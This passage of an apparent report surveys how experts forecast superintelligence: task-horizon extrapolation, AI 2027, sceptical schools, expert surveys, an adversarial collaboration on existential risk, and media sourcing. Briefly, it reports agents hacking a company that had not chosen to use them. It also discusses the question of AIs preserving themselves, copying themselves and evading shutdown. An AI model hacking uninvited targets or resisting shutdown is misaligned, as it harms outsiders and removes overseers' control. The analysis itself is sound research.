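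The school-age comparison is the weakest part of the argument. A model can be far better than a pupil at chemistry but worse at noticing that a question makes no sense. Researchers who wanted a less subjective measure of ability began to use the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### From a 12-hour task to a working month

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, times skilled people on a set of tasks, most of them in software, and then gives the same tasks to an AI system. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person, though the AI may finish much sooner. The leading model's horizon was about an hour in early 2025 and about 12 hours in February 2026.

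METR counts a working month as 167 hours, which is 3.8 doublings from 12 hours (log₂(167/12) ≈ 3.8). METR put the doubling time at about seven months for 2019 to 2025. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put it at 89 days for the period since 2024, while other estimates in 2026 gave about four months.

| Doubling time | Time for 3.8 doublings | Horizon reaches a working month in |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 11 months | January 2027 |
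| Four months | 15 months | May 2027 |
| Seven months | 27 months | May 2028 |

Here too, the doubling time matters more than the starting point. If the true horizon in February 2026 was only 6 hours, each date is just one doubling time later.

METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because it currently has too few long tasks. A model it tested in spring 2026 had already reached that limit. The table extends the trend to tasks about ten times longer than METR can reliably measure, so nobody could currently confirm that a system had reached that length. METR's tasks are also better defined than most work. They come with clear instructions and a way to score the result, while an employee with a month-long project often has to find out what her manager wants.

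Succeeding half the time is also a low standard. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, noticed in 2025 that METR's results roughly fitted a constant chance of failure for every minute of a task. If that still holds,

chance of success = 2^(−task length ÷ horizon)

A system with a 12-hour horizon would then be 99% reliable only on tasks of about ten minutes. To do month-long tasks with 99% reliability, it would need a 50% horizon of about 11,500 hours, which is 9.9 doublings from 12 hours. Systems would reach that horizon in mid-2029 if each doubling takes four months, or in late 2031 if each takes seven. People who quote May 2027 or 2031 may therefore be using the same trend but requiring different levels of reliability.

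### *AI 2027* and the remaining steps

The scenario *AI 2027* extends this kind of extrapolation to superintelligence. In the first half of the argument, AI companies automate programming, and a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. In the second half, AI does more and more of the research into better AI. *AI 2027* expresses this as a multiplier on the pace of progress. With a multiplier of 4, a year's improvement in algorithms takes three months. Each improvement raises the multiplier and so speeds up the next, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and superintelligence follows by the end of 2027.

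Many critics focus on the work that AI can't speed up. Suppose that 30 of every 100 days of research are spent waiting for experiments to run, and AI does everything else a hundred times faster. The 100 days shrink to 30.7, so research is only about 3.3 times as fast. The forecasters allow for such delays, but they have to rely largely on judgement to estimate their length.

They also gave considerable weight to a version of the task-horizon trend in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes four months, the next takes 3.6 and the one after that 3.24. Adding them all up gives

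4 + 3.6 + 3.24 + … = 4 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 40 months

On this curve, where each doubling takes less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, whether it started at a minute or a day. Some acceleration is reasonable to expect, since a person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one without learning much more. But a forecaster who chooses this curve has settled much of the question before looking at the data. The choice barely affects when the horizon reaches a working month, since 3.8 shrinking doublings take 13 months and equal ones take 15, but it greatly affects forecasts beyond that point.

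Even a reliable month-long horizon would apply only to software. To predict superintelligence from it, a forecaster must assume that the skill carries over to other intellectual work, including choosing which problems are worth a month, and that AI researchers speed up research by more than the remaining problems slow it down. Moravec's figure requires still more assumptions. The retina must be typical of the brain, and someone must write or train a program that uses the hardware as well as the brain uses its neurons.

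Neither figure shows how a machine would get from human ability to something far greater. Running a human-level mind faster may not be enough. Vinge asked readers to imagine a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of dog life would produce any human insight.

Evidence for the scaling forecasts has been mixed over the past two years. In 2025 GPT-5 disappointed many people, and Kokotajlo moved his median for AGI later, to 2030. But the task horizon kept growing, and his group still thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. If companies heed the calls for a slowdown in September 2026, the forecast dates will pass without a test of the theory.

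### The view that something essential is missing

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, think scaling optimists are extrapolating the wrong thing. In *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018), Marcus argued that neural networks need too many examples, generalise poorly beyond them and have no natural way to represent abstract rules. He wanted researchers to combine them with symbolic methods, in which a program manipulates explicit facts and rules. LeCun's *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) proposes instead that machines learn a model of how the world works, largely by observation, and plan by predicting what their actions will do.

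LeCun has also given a simple mathematical argument against language models that write one word after another. If each word has a chance *e* of taking the answer irrecoverably off course, then

chance that *n* words stay on course = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

If each word has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending an answer irrecoverably off course, a 1,000-word answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 10,000-word answer almost never does. This calculation depends on errors being irrecoverable. A system that rereads its work and fixes mistakes can make many errors and still succeed, as a human author does. A system that can't do this has to halve its error rate every time the task length doubles to keep the same chance of success.

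METR's results are a problem for this argument, because the horizon grew about twelvefold in a year. Either systems got much better at correcting themselves, or their uncorrected errors became about twelve times rarer. In another surprise, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language, without a symbolic proof program. Critics can answer that most work, unlike olympiad problems, is not short, self-contained or easy to mark.

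It's hard to say what would refute the view, because "present methods" keep changing. Companies now train models to reason through problems at length and let them run code. Marcus argued in 2025 that models that run code use the symbolic tools he had recommended. Scaling optimists see the same tools as small additions to a method that works. If such a system became superintelligent, both sides could claim to have predicted it.

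The school can't reach a date by extending a trend, since nobody can plot when a new idea will arrive. The more natural forecast is a wide spread of dates, with some probability on next year and some on the next century. People often take the school's members to be predicting a late date, but the need for breakthroughs doesn't imply that they are far off. McCarthy thought the hardware was already good enough, so on his view the breakthroughs could have come in any year.

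### AI as a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, separates three stages of AI progress: inventing methods, building products that use them, and adopting those products. Faster invention doesn't necessarily speed up the other two. Factories got little benefit from electric motors for decades, until owners rebuilt the factories around them. Hospitals and banks have further reasons to adopt AI slowly, because mistakes there are dangerous and regulators want evidence.

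Suppose a new ability takes 5 years to invent, 5 to turn into a dependable product and 20 to spread through the economy. If AI makes invention ten times faster, the total falls only from 30 years to 25.5. On these hypothetical figures, even a steep rise in METR's horizon would barely change when most people notice a difference.

They expect change to take decades, based on their comparison with earlier technologies, but they give no date for superintelligence because they doubt that the concept is useful. They think what matters is power over the world, which people have always increased with tools, and they expect people to use AI in the same way while keeping control of it.

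METR gave them some support in July 2025. It had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly allowed or forbade AI tools for each task. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers believed it had saved them time. The gap between the tools' test scores and their usefulness at work was plainly large. But the study tested tools from early 2025, when the task horizon was about an hour, so the result is weak evidence about today's tools.

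The events of summer 2026 fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view less well. OpenAI's agents hacked into another company that had not chosen to use them, so slow and careful adoption offered no protection. Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that hacking tools have always harmed people who never bought them, and that better security is the normal remedy. Still, their speed limit applies much less to harms that reach people uninvited than to benefits that customers must adopt.

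### Where the schools contradict one another

Each school depends on a premise that at least one of the others rejects.

| School | Premise it rejects | Who relies on that premise |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion | Human institutions will go on setting the pace once machines can do research | Narayanan and Kapoor |
| Hardware extrapolation | A theoretical breakthrough must come before faster machines are much use | McCarthy, and in a different form Marcus and LeCun |
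| Scaling optimism | Researchers must design the structure of intelligence themselves | Marcus |
| Something is missing | Better prediction of text will turn into general understanding | Scaling optimists |
| Normal technology | A more intelligent machine will quickly gain power over the world | Good, Vinge and Bostrom |

Suppose that in May 2027 a system completes half the month-long software tasks in a new METR set built to include tasks that long. Scaling optimists would say their trend had held. Marcus would ask how closely the tasks resembled the training data and whether the system had relied on symbolic tools. Narayanan and Kapoor would look at whether software companies were releasing better products. Anyone expecting an intelligence explosion would ask whether AI research had sped up, and by how much. The result would not affect Moravec's method, which depends on the price of computing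 and the size of the brain.

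## Whether experts' forecasts follow their field, employer or school of thought

Researchers who survey AI experts usually record where people work and what they study, but not their school of thought, so its influence can be seen only indirectly, in opinions that tend to go together or in differences between professions. The surveys show some of both. But opinions often vary more within a profession than between professions, and the widest gaps are over whether advanced AI would be dangerous. Almost none of the questions are about when superintelligence itself will arrive.

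### What AI researchers answer when the question changes

Grace and colleagues found a 69-year gap between the answers to two questions about human-level AI, the best-known effect of wording in this area. Answers to questions about danger depend just as much on wording. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, reports that roughly 40% of the researchers in Grace and colleagues' survey saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome from AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked a different sample what one thing worried them most, and only 3% named existential risk. Field's own respondents mostly agreed that such risks deserve attention.

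| Who answered | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2,778 researchers in 2023 | How likely is a catastrophic outcome from AI? | About 40% gave more than a 10% chance |
| 4,260 researchers in 2024 | What one thing most worries you about AI? | 3% named existential risk |
| 111 experts in Field's survey | Should technical AI researchers be concerned about catastrophic risks? | 77% agreed |

Such results don't necessarily conflict, as Ingrid's answers illustrated. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% might still name misinformation as her main worry because she sees it every day, and might think her colleagues should be concerned about both.

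The 3% also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%). No single worry dominated, and the largest category was malicious use at 10.6%. Combining existential risk with the four categories above would bring the share of answers about AI itself getting out of control to as much as 12%, more than malicious use alone. But malicious use and misuse belong together just as naturally, and they add up to about 20%.

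O'Donovan and colleagues think the 2023 survey's design undermines its findings. They note that AI Impacts, the organisation behind it, focuses on existential risk, and they object to treating researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They also think that asking for probabilities hides how divided and unsure researchers are. The complaint about division seems unfair, since thousands of different probabilities show disagreement better than a list of worries does. Their point about uncertainty is stronger, because the median time to human-level AI halved when Grace and colleagues asked for years instead of probabilities. Many respondents probably had no settled forecast until they were asked for one.

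Their own survey has a similar weakness. In it, 51% of researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither, but it gave them no definition of AGI and no date. Someone who expects AGI in 2030 and someone who expects it in 2500 would both agree.

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, found that 76% of 475 members thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, according to O'Donovan and colleagues. This question comes closest to asking researchers about a school of thought, because it asks them directly about the central claim of scaling optimism. Members who rejected that claim could still think AGI inevitable if they expected a new breakthrough. The AAAI was founded in 1979, long before neural networks dominated the field, so its members may include more people who trained in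 other methods. The term "current approaches" also covers more each year, as the dispute over models that run code shows.

Experts can disagree widely even on a question with a clear answer and a deadline. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a handful of famous problems in mathematics. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

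### "Tool" and "agent"

Field asked 111 people, most of them academics, how much they agreed with nine statements, to find out why experts disagree about the danger of AI. Field defined AGI as AI that is better than the best human scientists at research in science, technology, engineering and mathematics, which is closer to superintelligence than most survey definitions.

Field found two clusters of opinion. People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own also tended to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that "we can always just turn off our AIs". People who thought advanced AIs would develop a drive to preserve themselves tended to think researchers should worry about catastrophe. Similarly, O'Donovan and colleagues found that about 10% of researchers who did not think AGI was inevitable named hype as their main worry, compared with 2% of those who thought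 it was.

These clusters are looser than two camps. Field linked two opinions if their correlation was at least 0.25, and at that threshold one opinion accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also held opinions from both clusters. Since 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% agreed with both.

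The sharpest contrast was between safety researchers and everyone else. These are average ratings, from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement.

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine-learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |

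Industry staff agreed with the first statement slightly less than academics did, the opposite of what we would expect if working in industry made people optimistic about scaling. But the groups were tiny. Every average for the safety researchers is a whole number of sevenths (1.29 is 9 ÷ 7, for example), so only seven of them seem to have rated the statements. Most of the safety researchers in the sample also came from the Cambridge fellowship on which Field did the study, so their answers are a poor guide to what safety researchers in general think.

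Field also asked how well people knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AIs with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Another was scalable oversight, which means supervising systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the people who knew at least a fair amount about scalable oversight, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they don't know the research.

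They might equally avoid the research because they are sceptical, since few people study a danger they don't believe in. The link is not strong either, as the correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. Field also exaggerates the ignorance by writing in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew at least a fair amount about it, and 63% had at most heard of it.

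A vocabulary test partly measures which circles someone moves in. "Coherent extrapolated volition", the most obscure of the four terms, is Eliezer Yudkowsky's name for what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed. A computer scientist could have thought hard about what goals machines should have and never have come across the phrase.

### Five groups forecast the same economy

For the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. Respondents took about eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

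Respondents read three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, is as cheap and reliable as they are, and compresses years of research into months or days. Respondents estimated the probability that a panel of experts would pick each scenario as the best match for AI in 2030, then forecast economic growth with and without rapid progress.

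| Group | Chance of rapid progress by 2030 (middle half of answers) | Median annual growth, 2045–49 | Median annual growth, 2045–49, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 7–20% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI company and policy staff | 5–20% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 5–15% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 5–25% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

All the groups thought the rapid scenario the least likely, and their ranges overlap almost completely. An economist who gave it 20% was closer to many AI company employees than to a fellow economist who gave it 7%. Forecasts of near-term growth also differ more among economists than between the groups' medians. If AI progress is rapid, the group medians for 2025–29 run from 3.3% to 3.7%, while the middle half of economists' forecasts runs from 2.9% to 4.5%.

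The professions' forecasts diverge over the longer term. An economy growing at 3.5% a year doubles in 20 years, and one growing at 5.3% doubles in 13. The economists often explained their lower forecasts by comparing AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity. Narayanan and Kapoor reason the same way, so the comparison may reflect a school of thought, or just a knowledge of economic history. No group's median forecast came close to the roughly 30% annual growth that some economists discuss as a possible result of advanced AI.

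Karger and colleagues also asked whether economists disagree mainly about AI or about the economy. They divided the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2025–29 into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
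| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

They conclude that economists disagree much more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about whether it will arrive. Despite the 0.3%, economists also disagree about how likely rapid progress is. The top quarter gave the rapid scenario at least three times the probability that the bottom quarter did. This disagreement hardly affects their growth forecasts because they think rapid progress would add only about one percentage point to growth. If one economist gives the scenario a 7% chance and another gives it 20%, their growth forecasts differ by only about 0.13 points as a result. The same disagreement would show up directly in forecasts of superintelligence, which are about whether the technology will arrive.

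Karger and colleagues usually combine AI company employees and policy researchers into one group, which makes it hard to tell whether working for an AI company changes a forecast. The employees seem more moderate than some of their bosses. Dario Amodei suggested in 2025 that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within five years, while the combined group's median forecast for 2050 was 8%, even if AI progress is rapid. But the 27 employees were volunteers from several companies and may not be typical, and Karger and colleagues say their sample may have missed the people in the industry with the most extreme views.

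### Eight weeks of argument

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which experts and superforecasters debated threats to humanity for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments. The median AI expert gave AI a 3% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither group changed the other's forecasts much. Some readers suspected that the superforecasters had not properly heard the case for worry, and others that the experts had spent too long talking to people who agreed with them.

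The Institute tested these suspicions in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organisers recruited 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024). The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The concerned participants were safety researchers and generalists who knew about AI. The organisers began looking for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

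The sceptics first read Holden Karnofsky's *Most Important Century* essays and related material on AI risk. The two groups then debated on an online forum for eight weeks. Every fortnight, each participant had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's view. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with AI risk experts, including one from Google DeepMind. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours.

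The forecasters had to make predictions about "existential catastrophe", meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity does not recover. They also made predictions about AI's abilities and wider effects.

| Median forecast | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (first answer) | 0.10% | 25% |
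| AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100 (final answer) | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | In 2450 | In 2045 |

The concerned group's forecast was 250 times as high as the sceptics' at the start and about 170 times as high at the end. Most of the movement was on the concerned side, where six people lowered their estimates and none raised them. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and one corrected a typing error. Three of the six concerned forecasters who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take notice of AI after the release of GPT-4. The news persuaded these three at least as much as the sceptics did, and the sceptics may not have persuaded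 them at all.

By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they disagreed. Different expectations for the next few years also explained little of the disagreement. The participants and organisers proposed about 250 possible "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between a typical pair of opponents, or 1.2 points out of 22.7.

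The arithmetic of belief helps to explain why. Take someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25% and thinks there is a 20% chance of some reassuring discovery by 2030. If the discovery would bring her down to 6.2%, its absence must push her up to 29.7%, because the two must average out to what she believes now:

0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%

A reassuring discovery can change her mind a great deal, but most of the time she won't get one and will end up slightly more worried than before. Rosenberg and colleagues give these figures to show how informative the better questions were. For at least half of each group, the best question was about this informative.

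The two groups differed more over the long term. Both expected powerful AI by 2100, but they could still disagree about when, since someone who expects it in 2035 and someone who expects it in 2085 can both give it a 90% chance by 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues think one source of the dispute is how long AI will take to go far beyond human ability in all relevant domains. This is a disagreement about superintelligence, although the headline figures are about catastrophe. The groups also disagreed about whether AIs would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

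These disagreements rested on differences that had little to do with AI. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. The concerned group also gave more weight to arguments with many theoretical steps. The sceptics distrusted those arguments and said that demonstrations of dangerous abilities would shift their views. These differences are as much about method as belief, so they fit this report's idea of a school of thought better than anything in the surveys does.

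Such stubbornness is common among experts in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of the scholars surveyed said that they or their opponents had changed their minds to some extent during adversarial collaborations, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated.

### Selection, influence or better information

Suppose that in a survey, a safety researcher expects superintelligence in 2035 and an economist expects it in 2080. The safety researcher may have chosen her job because she already expected superintelligence soon, she may have picked up the view from her colleagues, or she may have learned something at work that the economist doesn't know. A survey taken at a single time would give the same results in all three cases, so it cannot show that a school of thought causes a forecast.

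Selection is the most plausible of these causes. Philosophers of religion are much more likely than other philosophers to believe in God, and few people think this is only because they have studied the arguments. The pattern in AI is similar. In early 2021, 91% of researchers working on long-term AI topics, at places such as OpenAI and DeepMind, gave at least a 10% chance that AI failing to do what people intended would drastically reduce the value of the future. In 2022, 48% of researchers who had recently published at two large machine-learning conferences gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad long-term outcome. The questions differed, which probably explains some of the gap, but people who expect AI to go well also have little reason to spend their careers studying how it could fail.

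Selection also affects who answers surveys. O'Donovan and colleagues got a response rate of 7.6%. In a hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers, 200 expect superintelligence soon. If 15% of those 200 reply and 5.75% of the other 800 do, the survey gets 30 + 46 = 76 replies, which is also 7.6%. About 39% of the respondents expect superintelligence soon, compared with 20% of the field. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts for their five-group survey, and 147 finished it, or 3%. They reweighted the economists by experience and continent, but nobody can reweight by opinion without knowing the opinions of the people who didn't respond.

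The evidence that employers shape experts' forecasts is weak, though people often suspect that they do. In the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues, researchers in companies were more likely than those in universities to say that the public worries too much about AI, as one might expect. But they were also more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% against 4%), which would be odd if their employers had taught them to believe it. Staff at the few companies building the most advanced systems might answer differently from the rest of industry, but these surveys included too few of them to tell.

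Colleagues may matter more than employers. In the adversarial collaboration, one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that participants saw a change of mind among people they trusted as a sign of important new evidence than that they were admitting to following the crowd. That would be sensible, but a group can still hold on to a view partly because each member is watching the others.

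The sceptics' median forecast rose by only 0.02 points over 80 hours of reading and argument. It should have moved much closer to the concerned group's if the groups disagreed only because the concerned group knew more. The project was a better test of whether the sceptics lacked information than of whether the concerned group did, because the organisers gave the sceptics a reading list of arguments for concern, and Rosenberg and colleagues mention no matching list for the concerned group. It couldn't test the effect of information that participants did not have or could not share, such as results from unreleased systems.

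Field tested a much smaller intervention. Each participant read one of four short texts, including a warning by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, an extract from Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* and, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention AGI. None had a clear effect on participants' opinions. Only 87 people reached this part of the study, or about 22 per text if the groups were equal. With so few, Field could reliably detect only effects about four times as large as those Brodeur and colleagues had planned to detect, so the result rules out a dramatic change in opinion but not a modest one.

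To separate these causes, researchers would have to question people before they choose a field and again after several years in it. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel could help, because the institute questions the same people over three years. If members who move from a university to an AI company forecast earlier dates after the move, and similar people who stay do not, that would be evidence that the new employer influenced their forecasts. If the movers already forecast earlier dates than their colleagues before they left, that would suggest that AI companies attract people who expect superintelligence sooner.

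### The certainty trough

A person's distance from the research may affect how sure she is, whatever date she gives. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie proposed such a link after studying the guidance systems of nuclear missiles. Engineers who built and tested the systems knew their weaknesses and were unsure how accurate they would be in a war. People one step removed, who relied on the systems but did not build them, were the most confident. People further away, such as opponents of the programme, were very doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the "certainty trough" because a graph of uncertainty against distance starts high, dips in the middle and rises again.

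In AI, engineers would be closest to the research and outside critics furthest from it, with executives, investors and policy staff in between. If MacKenzie's pattern holds, the most confident forecasts of superintelligence would come from this middle group, who know the research second-hand.

O'Donovan and colleagues think their survey supports part of this idea, because it shows a wide range of opinion among the people closest to the technology. But they surveyed only researchers and compared them with polls of the public, so they had no separate group in between. A range of opinion is also different from uncertainty, since people can disagree about a date while each is certain of their own answer.

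The five-group survey allows a better test, because respondents gave a range as well as a best guess, with a 10% chance that the truth would fall below the range and a 10% chance that it would fall above it. For growth in 2045–49 after rapid AI progress, the typical range was 2.3–9.3% among AI company and policy staff (7 points wide), 1–7% among both economists and superforecasters (6 points), and 2.5–7.1% among the public (4.6 points). The group nearest to AI was the least certain, as MacKenzie would predict. The public was the most certain, although MacKenzie would predict that it would be less certain than the economists.

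This is a rough test. The merged AI group hides the distinction that matters, between people who build the systems and people who watch them. The group's range may be wider partly because its forecasts are higher. The public also gave inconsistent sets of forecasts more often than the experts did, so some of the public's narrow ranges may come from confusion about percentiles.

It's also unclear what people's distance should be measured from. Economists are a step removed from AI but know more than anyone about growth. The safety researchers in Field's survey gave some of the most extreme ratings. This fits the trough if they are at middle distance, because they study systems that others build, but contradicts it if they count as the people closest to the question of danger. A fair test would have to fix these distances before anyone answered, then compare the ranges of dates that engineers,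 executives and critics give for superintelligence.

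## How news coverage selects which predictions are heard

Thousands of AI researchers have given forecasts in surveys, but a newspaper reader may hear from only a handful of them. Studies of AI news show that journalists have relied heavily on a few famous people, many with ties to technology companies. These studies cover AI news in general and don't count forecasts of superintelligence separately. They also measure what the press published, which may differ from what readers believed.

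### How a forecaster becomes a regular source

A forecaster first needs a way to reach reporters. In interviews for the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?* (2019), one British technology journalist reported getting at least one email a day that mentioned AI. Large technology companies employ publicity staff to send such emails, and many universities can't match them. Some of the journalists interviewed strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly.

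The prediction also has to attract readers. Several journalists at tabloids and online-only outlets had traffic targets, which pushed them towards topics that had done well before. A forecast that machines will outthink everyone by 2030 probably attracts more readers than one of slow and uneven improvement, even if equally careful researchers made both.

Reporters are more likely to quote someone who has already been quoted. Finding a new source takes time, and the person may say nothing usable, so a reporter with a deadline calls someone who spoke well last time. One journalist admitted to sticking with such people "for maybe too long". Reporters also look for sources in other outlets' articles, and some reuse the quotations, which a tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". A researcher can therefore give one interview and appear in several newspapers. Each appearance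 makes the researcher better known as an expert, which gives other reporters a reason to call.

This process can make one person famous even if others are just as well qualified. Suppose Anna and Ben are equally good researchers, newspapers have quoted each of them once, and each new reporter picks one of them with a probability proportional to their past quotations. The first reporter is equally likely to call either. If she calls Anna, the next reporter is twice as likely to call Anna as Ben. Over many articles, every split of the quotations is equally likely, so there is a 50% chance that one of them ends up with at least three-quarters of the total. If Anna expects superintelligence soon and Ben doesn't, readers could easily hear far more of one view than the other purely by luck.

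### Who appeared in the news before ChatGPT

Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2018), in *An Industry-Led Debate*, examined eight months of AI coverage in six British outlets, a total of 760 articles according to Silicon Republic's *Should we believe the hype?* Nearly 60% of the articles were about new products, announcements and other industry initiatives. Elon Musk appeared in 12%, or about 90. These figures come from the Oxford Internet Institute's press release, *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018), which also says that a third of the articles were based on industry sources. The researchers later described that figure as a third of "unique sources". If they counted each person once, it doesn't show how often readers came across someone as prominent as Musk.

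*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) misstates another well-known figure when it reports that the ten most cited AI scholars take up 70% of the media space in Britain and the United States. The figure comes from the Reuters Institute study, which listed the 150 academic AI specialists in each country whose work other scholars cited most, then searched 34 British and 80 American outlets for their names, from 1980 to September 2019. The ten people with the most news mentions received at least 70% of the mentions that went to those 150, while the ten most cited scholars received very little coverage. The sample left out company heads without a university post, politicians and campaigners, so the 70% is not a share of all AI news.

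| Group within each country's 150 | News mentions, UK | Academic citations, UK | News mentions, US | Academic citations, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten with the most news mentions | 76.9% | 9.1% | 70.0% | 7.9% |
| Ten with the most academic citations | 7.5% | 27.4% | 3.6% | 20.2% |
| Those with industry ties (20 in the UK, 29 in the US) | 56.6% | 15.0% | 71.9% | 19.3% |

More than half of the researchers on each list had no news mentions. On average, a researcher with industry ties received about 8 times as many mentions as one without in Britain, and about 11 times as many in the United States. The study's statistical model gives much larger ratios, 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States, but the study describes these as very uncertain. It also can't establish whether company publicity made these academics famous or companies hired academics who were already famous.

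A few reporters also wrote much of the coverage. Ryazanov and colleagues cite a study by Nguyen and Hekman of 3,098 articles published by four British and American outlets over 11 years. Cade Metz of the New York Times wrote more than 200 of them. Metz says that when ChatGPT appeared he was "essentially the only reporter covering this stuff" at the paper, according to The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* (2026). One person's contacts could therefore affect which forecasts millions of readers saw. AI has since become part of almost every reporter's job. That probably makes coverage more varied, but reporters new to a subject may also depend more on familiar names.

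### Whom journalists have quoted since

All those counts predate ChatGPT, and recent ones are less consistent. Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, examined a sample of New York Times articles from January to March 2024 and found that 67% of the people quoted worked in commercial technology. That is twice the share of industry sources in the British study, but she covered only one American newspaper and doesn't say how many articles she read, so the two figures don't show a trend.

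Barakat also noticed that the paper called company staff "AI experts", but in one article called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Academics and campaigners usually appeared as sceptics. A reader could conclude that the people who know most about AI all work for companies and that doubts come from people who know less.

German newspapers were more balanced. In *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, Lüders, Promies and colleagues studied articles about AI text generators in ten German newspapers from November 2022 to April 2024, and found that scientists and businesspeople appeared about equally often. This may be partly because most of the leading AI companies are American, so German reporters have fewer local executives to call. But the articles still contained more practical knowledge of building AI than scientific knowledge of how it works, and few independent assessments.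 So a newspaper can quote as many scientists as executives and still give readers little help in judging an executive's forecast.

The word "AI" may affect whom reporters quote. According to *AI hype in journalism*, journalists quoted government officials in earlier stories about automation but shifted to technology executives once "AI" became the usual label.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2025 or 2026. One would be useful because some of the most prominent warnings of September 2026 came from two researchers, Coxon and Hubinger. If journalists now quote company researchers instead of executives, the industry's share of quotations could stay the same while readers hear very different forecasts.

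### More articles and more warnings

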